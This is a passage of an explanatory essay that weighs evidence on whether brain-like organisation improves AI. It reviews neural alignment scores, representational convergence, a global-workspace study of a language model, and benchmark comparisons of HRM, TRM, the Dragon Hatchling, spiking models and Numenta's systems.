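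Studies of language have a similar problem. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the way researchers divide their data can inflate scores. Brain activity changes slowly, so if neighbouring sentences from the same passage appear in both the training and test data, a formula can do well by tracking time rather than language. On data divided this way, a simple measure of closeness in time outperformed the language models. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided this by testing on new topics, which halved the trained models' raw scores. They concluded that models still fell well short of the noise ceiling on these stricter tests.

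Even with the stricter division, untrained models, which have random weights and encode no grammar or facts, kept about half the alignment of trained ones. Combining information across words seems to be what matters, rather than any resemblance between the transformer's architecture and the brain's. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that simply averaging the lists of numbers that represent the words so far also did fairly well. Feghhi and colleagues found that, in the dataset they examined most closely, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage fully accounted for the untrained models' success. Gokce and Schrimpf also found high neural alignment in untrained vision networks built mainly from convolutions.

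Regression also works in only one direction. It tests whether a model contains information that predicts the brain, and ignores anything else the model contains. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) accepts that language models and the brain's language network have something in common, but notes that the models also learn things outside normal human language skills, such as when to start a new line. A model could contain a lot of this and still get a perfect regression score.

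The measure still has some value despite these criticisms. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an attempt to train brain alignment out of language models while preserving their ability to model text. The altered models did worse on tests of linguistic skill than control models that kept their alignment. This suggests that at least some of what models share with the brain is useful for language. But brain recordings contain information about the sentences people are reading, so removing whatever predicts the recordings may also remove information that any system would need to understand those sentences, however it was organised.

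The scores are even weaker evidence about architecture. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks based on convolution, attention or feedback connections reached similar scores when they had enough training data. A high score therefore shows that a network and the brain distinguish between inputs in partly similar ways, but not that they are organised alike.

### Convergence between networks

A broader version of the idea is that all capable networks, and brains too, come to represent the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

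To test this, Huh and colleagues used about 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model and counted how many of the ten were the same. Two matches would give a score of 0.2. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models. However, the highest score was only about 0.16, which is well above the 0.01 expected by chance but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether it indicated strong or weak agreement.

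They suggested that networks might converge by learning how often things occur together. A standard measure of this is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)))

If cups and saucers each appear in 1% of scenes, they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes by chance. If they appear together in 0.5%, their pointwise mutual information is log 50, or about 3.9. A vision model could learn this association from photographs and a language model from sentences, and both might then give cups and saucers similar representations.

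Later work has weakened the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that some measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, different networks still tended to place the same items close together, but most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly reports that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models holds only for the measure based on neighbouring items.

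Philosophical objections concern what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of model arrange meanings in similar ways, but rejects the further claim that they are converging on reality. Huh and colleagues described reality as a probability distribution over events, and a distribution is not a representation that others could come to match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations cannot determine what a network represents. If an internal state becomes active for horses and also for cows seen in poor light, it might represent horses, sometimes mistakenly, or anything that looks like a horse.

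*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to brains by treating pictures, text and brain activity as different views of the same reality. If so, whatever moves models towards an ideal representation should also make them more like brains. The plateaus that AlKhamissi, Gokce and their colleagues found are hard to reconcile with this, unless the networks and brain regions they studied had already converged on the part of reality that both represent. Even complete convergence would leave open whether advanced AI must be organised like the brain, because two systems can represent the same facts but learn and apply them in entirely different ways.

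### A global workspace in language models

Better evidence about organisation came in July 2026 from the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers tested for a structure like the one in global workspace theory, which the LIDA architecture copied deliberately. In that theory, most of the brain's specialised processes work unconsciously, and only a little information at a time enters the workspace they share. A person can report that information, keep it in mind and reason with it. In the version developed by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux, information enters through a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity called ignition.

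Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking for ideas that a model was ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in a token's list of numbers, h, would affect the final lists at that point and later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

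Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranking of words the model is inclined to output, now or later. The researchers called the part of the model's activity corresponding to a few of these words the J-space. It accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activity.

The researchers then changed the J-space to test its effect. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model was using the information.

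The theory also requires that many processes can use the same information. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures came when the original word had been weak in the J-space, so the method may miss some of what the model uses.

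Some processing bypassed the J-space, as unconscious processing bypasses the workspace in the theory. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space contents badly damaged the model's multi-step reasoning but barely affected simpler skills, such as judging whether a review was positive.

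The J-space also had limited capacity. About 25 of its words were typically active at once, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point. The researchers also found something resembling ignition. When they gave the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions, activity in the early layers changed smoothly with the mix. From a little over a third of the way through the network, however, it settled close to the pattern for one country or the other.

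Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have found the brain's architecture. The brain's workspace depends on signals circulating between regions, and a standard transformer has no such circulation. They found no clearly separate specialised processors in the models. Unlike a person's workspace, a transformer's does not have to keep information active, because the model has exact access to earlier text. They took no position on whether the models have conscious experiences.

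Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Their response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes close parallels with the human workspace as well as limits to them, and proposes further tests.

This is the best evidence so far that training can produce a brain-like organisation without it being designed in, and it concerns procedure (Marr's middle level) as well as behaviour. A plausible explanation is that a system that solves problems in several steps can save effort by storing each result once, in a form that many of its parts can use. If that is true of any efficient reasoner, a general intelligence may well need some kind of workspace.

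The transformer's design may have contributed, because all its layers read from and write to the same running list. The design cannot be the whole explanation, since later layers amplified J-space information up to about ten times as strongly as random information in the same list. But a network without a shared list might have solved the problem differently.

The comparison also depends on the theory being right about the brain, which neuroscientists dispute. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of the theory, published an experiment with 256 people. The theory predicted a second ignition when a picture disappeared, but the researchers mostly failed to find one. If the brain has no such workspace, the models resemble only a theory of the brain.

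Language models are not an independent test of convergence either, because they learn from human writing. People write down their reasoning one step at a time, and a model that learns to continue such text might come to work in a similar way for that reason alone. A machine that learned only from video and its own movements would be a fairer test. If it also developed a small shared store for deliberate reasoning, human text could not be the cause.

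## Whether building in brain organisation makes AI systems better

Researchers can test directly whether brain-like organisation improves AI systems by comparing a system that has it with one that doesn't. The two systems should have the same size, training data and computation, since any of these could explain a difference in performance. Few published comparisons meet this standard, but several independent groups have tested one design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, in this way.

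### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network for solving puzzles, in June 2025. Its design, described in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is based on three observations about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas do, slow and fast rhythms of activity occur together, and feedback connections let the brain refine its first interpretations.

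HRM has a fast module, L, and a slow module, H, which are small transformers of identical design. Each carries forward a list of numbers, its state z:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps

Here x is the puzzle, and HRM reads its answer from the slow module's state. Wang and colleagues intended the slow module to plan and the fast one to work out details. Networks that repeat a calculation often settle into a fixed state early, after which further steps change nothing. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid this, so in HRM each update of the slow module gives the fast one a new problem to work on.

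An outer loop then repeats this process up to 16 times, starting each pass from the state the last one reached. During training, the program checks the answer after every pass and adjusts the weights. It sends the error back through only the last step of each module, partly because a brain is unlikely to keep a full record of its past states and work backwards through it.

HRM has 27 million parameters, and the team trained it on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of Chollet's grid puzzles, and 5% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It also solved 55% of a set of very difficult Sudokus and 74.5% of a set of large mazes. A transformer of the same size that answered in a single pass scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

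Wang and colleagues also compared the trained network with a mouse's cortex. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent ways a system's activity varies:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Equal variation in three directions gives a ratio of 3, and variation almost entirely in one direction gives a ratio of about 1. The ratio was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, a threefold difference. In the mouse brain, the ratio is about 2.25 times as high in higher areas as in lower ones. An untrained HRM showed no such difference between its modules, so the difference came from training. The team acknowledged that this evidence is correlational, and it does not show that the difference helps HRM solve puzzles.

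### What produced HRM's score

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a test of HRM on puzzles that are not public. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which it did not consider meaningful progress.

ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters, and left everything else unchanged. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap. With only one pass of the outer loop, the two did equally well.

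The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in one pass.

The original comparison was misleading because HRM's two modules weren't its only difference from the transformer that scored 21%. HRM also had an outer loop and repeated correction during training. ARC Prize changed only the modules, so its comparison isolates the effect of the hierarchy, which was small.

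The loop is brain-like in a loose sense, as an advocate of brain-based AI could point out, because the cortex is full of feedback. Wang and colleagues cited feedback in the brain as a reason for repeating the calculation. But repeating a calculation to improve an answer is also one of the oldest techniques in computing, and a 2018 design called the Universal Transformer had already combined a similar loop with a rule for when to stop.

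ARC Prize also found that HRM learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers to be predicted. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those examples alone, without the other 560 puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives a label for the puzzle instead of the worked examples. It must have learned what that label means during training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle with a new label, whereas a person can solve a puzzle of this kind a minute after first seeing it.

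The researcher who led ARC Prize's analysis works at Ndea, Chollet's company, which is pursuing a rival approach to AGI. But academics soon reached the same conclusion about the hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The simpler model did as well or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for the original. Tomaso Poggio had no obvious reason to want the brain-inspired design to fail, since he worked with Marr on vision in the 1970s and has spent much of his career looking for links between brains and machines.

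### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, simplified HRM further in *Less is More* (2025). She complained that HRM's biological justification made it hard to tell which parts helped and why. She interpreted the two states more plainly, with the slow one holding a draft answer and the fast one holding working notes. Someone solving a Sudoku might similarly keep the grid separate from notes in the margin.

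Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network for both. It revises the notes six times using the puzzle and the current draft, then revises the draft using the notes, and repeats. With 7 million parameters it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and solved 85.3% of the mazes. A 5-million-parameter version without attention solved 87.4% of the Sudokus. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one feature of this version at a time.

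| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and draft | 82.4% |
| Notes split into several states | 77.6% |
| One state for both notes and draft | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut for sending errors back | 56.5% |

Using separate networks, the feature closest to HRM's hierarchy, made the model worse, perhaps because the extra parameters helped it memorise the training puzzles. Keeping two states helped, but Jolicoeur-Martineau could explain why without referring to the brain.

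HRM's training shortcut hurt its performance most. Wang and colleagues had defended the shortcut partly as biologically plausible, but it is mathematically justified only if the network has settled into a fixed state. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM violates this assumption and tends to stay in the first fixed state it reaches, which may represent a wrong answer. In this case, an attempt to make the system more like the brain reduced its accuracy. This doesn't show that the brain learns poorly, because nobody knows whether it uses anything like this shortcut.

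TRM is larger than its name suggests because, like HRM, it stores a separate list of numbers for every puzzle label, including labels for rotated and recoloured copies of each puzzle. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) counts about 449 million parameters in each model's lists, on top of HRM's 27 million and TRM's 7 million. With the lists included, TRM is only about 4% smaller than HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM also depends completely on the labels, solving no puzzles when the correct label was replaced with a blank or random one. The same paper found that combining the answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle added nearly 11 points to TRM's score.

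### Two speeds without two modules

Later experiments mostly confirm that HRM's separate modules are unnecessary. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of parameters. Sharing worked better for mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separation worked slightly better for Sudoku and for predicting the Game of Life simulation. The two were almost equal at arithmetic puzzles.

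How much repeating the calculation helped also depended on the task. In the same study, HRM solved 50% of the Sudokus and a network without repetition solved 18%. On the mazes, the scores were 71% and 8%. The gap was smaller on ARC-AGI-1, where they scored 40% and 34%.

A hierarchy could be worth having if it makes a network easier to understand, even if it does not improve the network's score. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a repeating transformer without a hierarchy was slightly better than HRM at Sudoku, but that HRM's two states did separate jobs that researchers could identify and alter.

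HRM's two speeds have held up better than its two modules. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, built a model with one network and one state, in which each number changes at its own speed:

s ← (1 − a)s + a f(s, x)

If a is 1, the new result replaces the old value. If a is 1/49, the value moves only about 2% of the way towards the new result. The model spreads its numbers between these two speeds, and its answer comes from the slower half.

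This model solved 91.2% of the Sudokus, compared with 81.9% when every number changed at the same intermediate speed. With *a* set to 1 throughout, it solved only 55%, despite getting 99.3% of the training puzzles right. Slower change therefore seems to help mainly by preventing memorisation, and using a range of speeds adds about nine percentage points. The model also scored 50% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly better than TRM.

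This modestly supports one of the ideas Wang and colleagues took from neuroscience. But the nine-point gain comes from two training runs of each version on one kind of puzzle. Engineers had also built networks with parts running at different speeds before HRM, including the Clockwork RNN of 2014.

### HRM for language

The strongest evidence for HRM comes from its own developers. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter language model of this design for about $1,500. They compared it with a transformer that had the same number of parameters, kind of training data and amount of training computation. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, HRM-Text scored 60.7% and the transformer 53.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, HRM-Text scored 84.5% and the transformer 75.1%.

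The team also trained the models to predict only the answers to questions, and let them use the whole question when processing each word of it. These training changes alone raised the transformer's score by 12.6 points on MMLU and 26.7 on GSM8K. Switching to HRM's architecture added another 7.6 and 9.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the training method.

Part of the architecture's benefit must come from repeating calculations, because the transformer didn't repeat any. But HRM-Text also did better than a looped transformer trained with the same amount of computation, scoring 82.2% against 76.2% on DROP, a test of reasoning about a passage of text. This suggests that processing at two speeds can help with language, beyond the benefit of repetition. The company reported these figures itself, and only for models of up to one billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

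Sapient also reports that HRM-Text needed 100 to 900 times fewer training tokens than open models with similar scores. This difference should not be credited to the brain-like design, because the open models learned mostly from raw text, while HRM-Text learned from questions and answers that resembled the tests. Larger models wrote some of those questions and answers, and HRM-Text's training total does not include the computation used to train those models.

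### The Dragon Hatchling

The Dragon Hatchling, a language model from the AI company Pathway, takes its inspiration from individual neurons and synapses. Adrian Kosowski and colleagues described it in *The Dragon Hatchling: The Missing Link between the Transformer and Models of the Brain* (2025). Its working memory consists of changes in the connections between artificial neurons. In simplified form, the connection from neuron i to neuron j changes by

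σᵢⱼ ← σᵢⱼ + xᵢyⱼ

where x and y are the two neurons' activities. This is a version of Hebb's rule, by which neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. Only about 5% of the neurons are active at a time.

The team compared it with transformers based on GPT-2, a 2019 design, with 10 million to one billion parameters. With the same training data, the two were about equally good at modelling language and translating. The result shows that a network with some brain-like features can match an older transformer at these sizes, but not that the features improve accuracy.

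The comparison is only partly between brain and transformer, because the version that runs on ordinary chips also uses a form of attention. The rule for strengthening connections is close to the one used in the running memories of some Qwen models. Kosowski and colleagues saw interpretability as another advantage, and found individual connections that responded to particular concepts, such as currencies or countries.

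### Spiking language models

The main purpose of spiking models is to save energy. A real neuron uses little energy when it is not firing, and a chip could likewise save energy by skipping artificial neurons whose output is zero.

SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025, began as an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-7B. The team replaced its attention with kinds that need less computation, trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, and converted its activity into counts of spikes. SpikingBrain kept roughly 90% of the original's performance on standard tests and began answering more than 100 times sooner when the input was four million tokens long.

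The faster response came from the attention method, which needs less computation and does not require spikes. The spikes made about 69% of the values zero. The team calculated that this would save a great deal of energy on suitable hardware, but it ran the model on conventional chips, which cannot easily skip scattered zeros. SpikingBrain therefore shows that a spiking model can remain fairly capable, but its energy savings are still an estimate.

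In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues directly measured the energy use of a language model on Loihi 2, an Intel research chip modelled loosely on the brain. The model, which had 370 million parameters, ran up to three times as fast as a comparable transformer running on a small conventional chip, and used about half the energy. Because both the model and the chip were different, the experiment doesn't show how much either contributed. Lower energy use also wouldn't make a model more intelligent, although a developer could use the savings for a larger one.

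### Learning from fewer examples

Dileep George, who had helped Hawkins start Numenta, later co-founded Vicarious, a company that aimed to build AI that could learn from less data. In 2017 its researchers described the recursive cortical network, which read the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. The network represented outlines and surfaces separately, used sideways connections to keep outlines continuous, and used feedback to check which combination of letters best explained the whole image. Each of these features had a parallel in research on the visual cortex.

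Vicarious's recursive cortical network learned from a few clean examples of each character and solved 66.6% of puzzles from reCAPTCHA, a widely used system. In 2014 Google researchers had reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest reCAPTCHA puzzles with a convolutional network, but it had learned from millions of labelled images. Vicarious's network needed far less data and was also more flexible. When the team spaced the letters 15% further apart, the accuracy of a convolutional network trained for comparison fell from about 90% to 38%, while the recursive cortical network's accuracy improved.

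The brain-like structure probably helped, because it let the system treat letters as solid shapes that can overlap. But the designers had built in this knowledge about objects and could have done so without studying the cortex. The approach never matched deep learning on ordinary photographs, where designers have much more to specify.

Numenta's hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) learned sequences continuously. Each artificial cell became ready to fire when it detected certain patterns in the recent activity of other cells. Cells that were ready fired first and stopped their neighbours from firing, so different cells represented the same input in different contexts. After learning the sequences ABCD and XBCY, for example, the network could use different cells for C in each and correctly predict D after ABC and Y after XBC.

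HTM worked best on streams of data that change over time. In a 2016 study by Numenta, it predicted demand for New York taxis about as well as a standard recurrent network, and adapted faster when the pattern changed. In 2017 it scored 70.1 out of 100 on a test of detecting unusual events, and the next-best method scored 69.9. Numenta had designed the test, and Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later argued that this and similar tests contained badly labelled data.

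The Thousand Brains Project, which Numenta started in 2024, is based on Hawkins's later theory. Its first system, Monty, has modules that act as cortical columns and record which features they sense at which locations. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. When they taught it the objects one after another, it still recognised the earlier ones, while a vision transformer forgot them. Letting several modules vote also helped Monty identify objects in fewer steps.

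The voting result isolates the effect of one brain-inspired feature, because the team compared Monty with and without it. The advantage in memory has a simpler explanation. Monty stores a separate model of each object, so learning about a mug cannot overwrite what it stored about a banana. Any system with separate records would have this advantage, even if it did not resemble the cortex. The simulation also gives Monty the exact position of its sensor, which a real robot would have to estimate.

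### Comparing small systems with large ones

Small brain-inspired systems sometimes beat leading language models, but these comparisons can overstate the small system's ability. HRM scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 than OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which scored 34.5%, but HRM had trained on examples from the test puzzles and could do no other task. The Sudoku results are even less informative. Wang and colleagues reported that leading language models solved none of their puzzles, but they had graded the puzzles' difficulty with tdoku, a program that solves them without a neural network. A language model that can write and run programs could solve them the same way.

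Comparisons can also be unfair to the brain-inspired system. Thousands of engineers have spent years improving transformers and the chips that run them, while most alternatives come from small teams that can afford only a few training runs. A new design may do worse only because nobody has yet found the best settings for it.

Giving both designs the same data and computation is fairer, but the result may change with the size of the models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that transformers' advantage over an older kind of recurrent network grew as the models got larger. A comparison of small models alone could therefore have underestimated the transformer. Researchers would learn more by training a brain-like design and a well-tuned transformer this way at several sizes and seeing whether the gap widens or closes.
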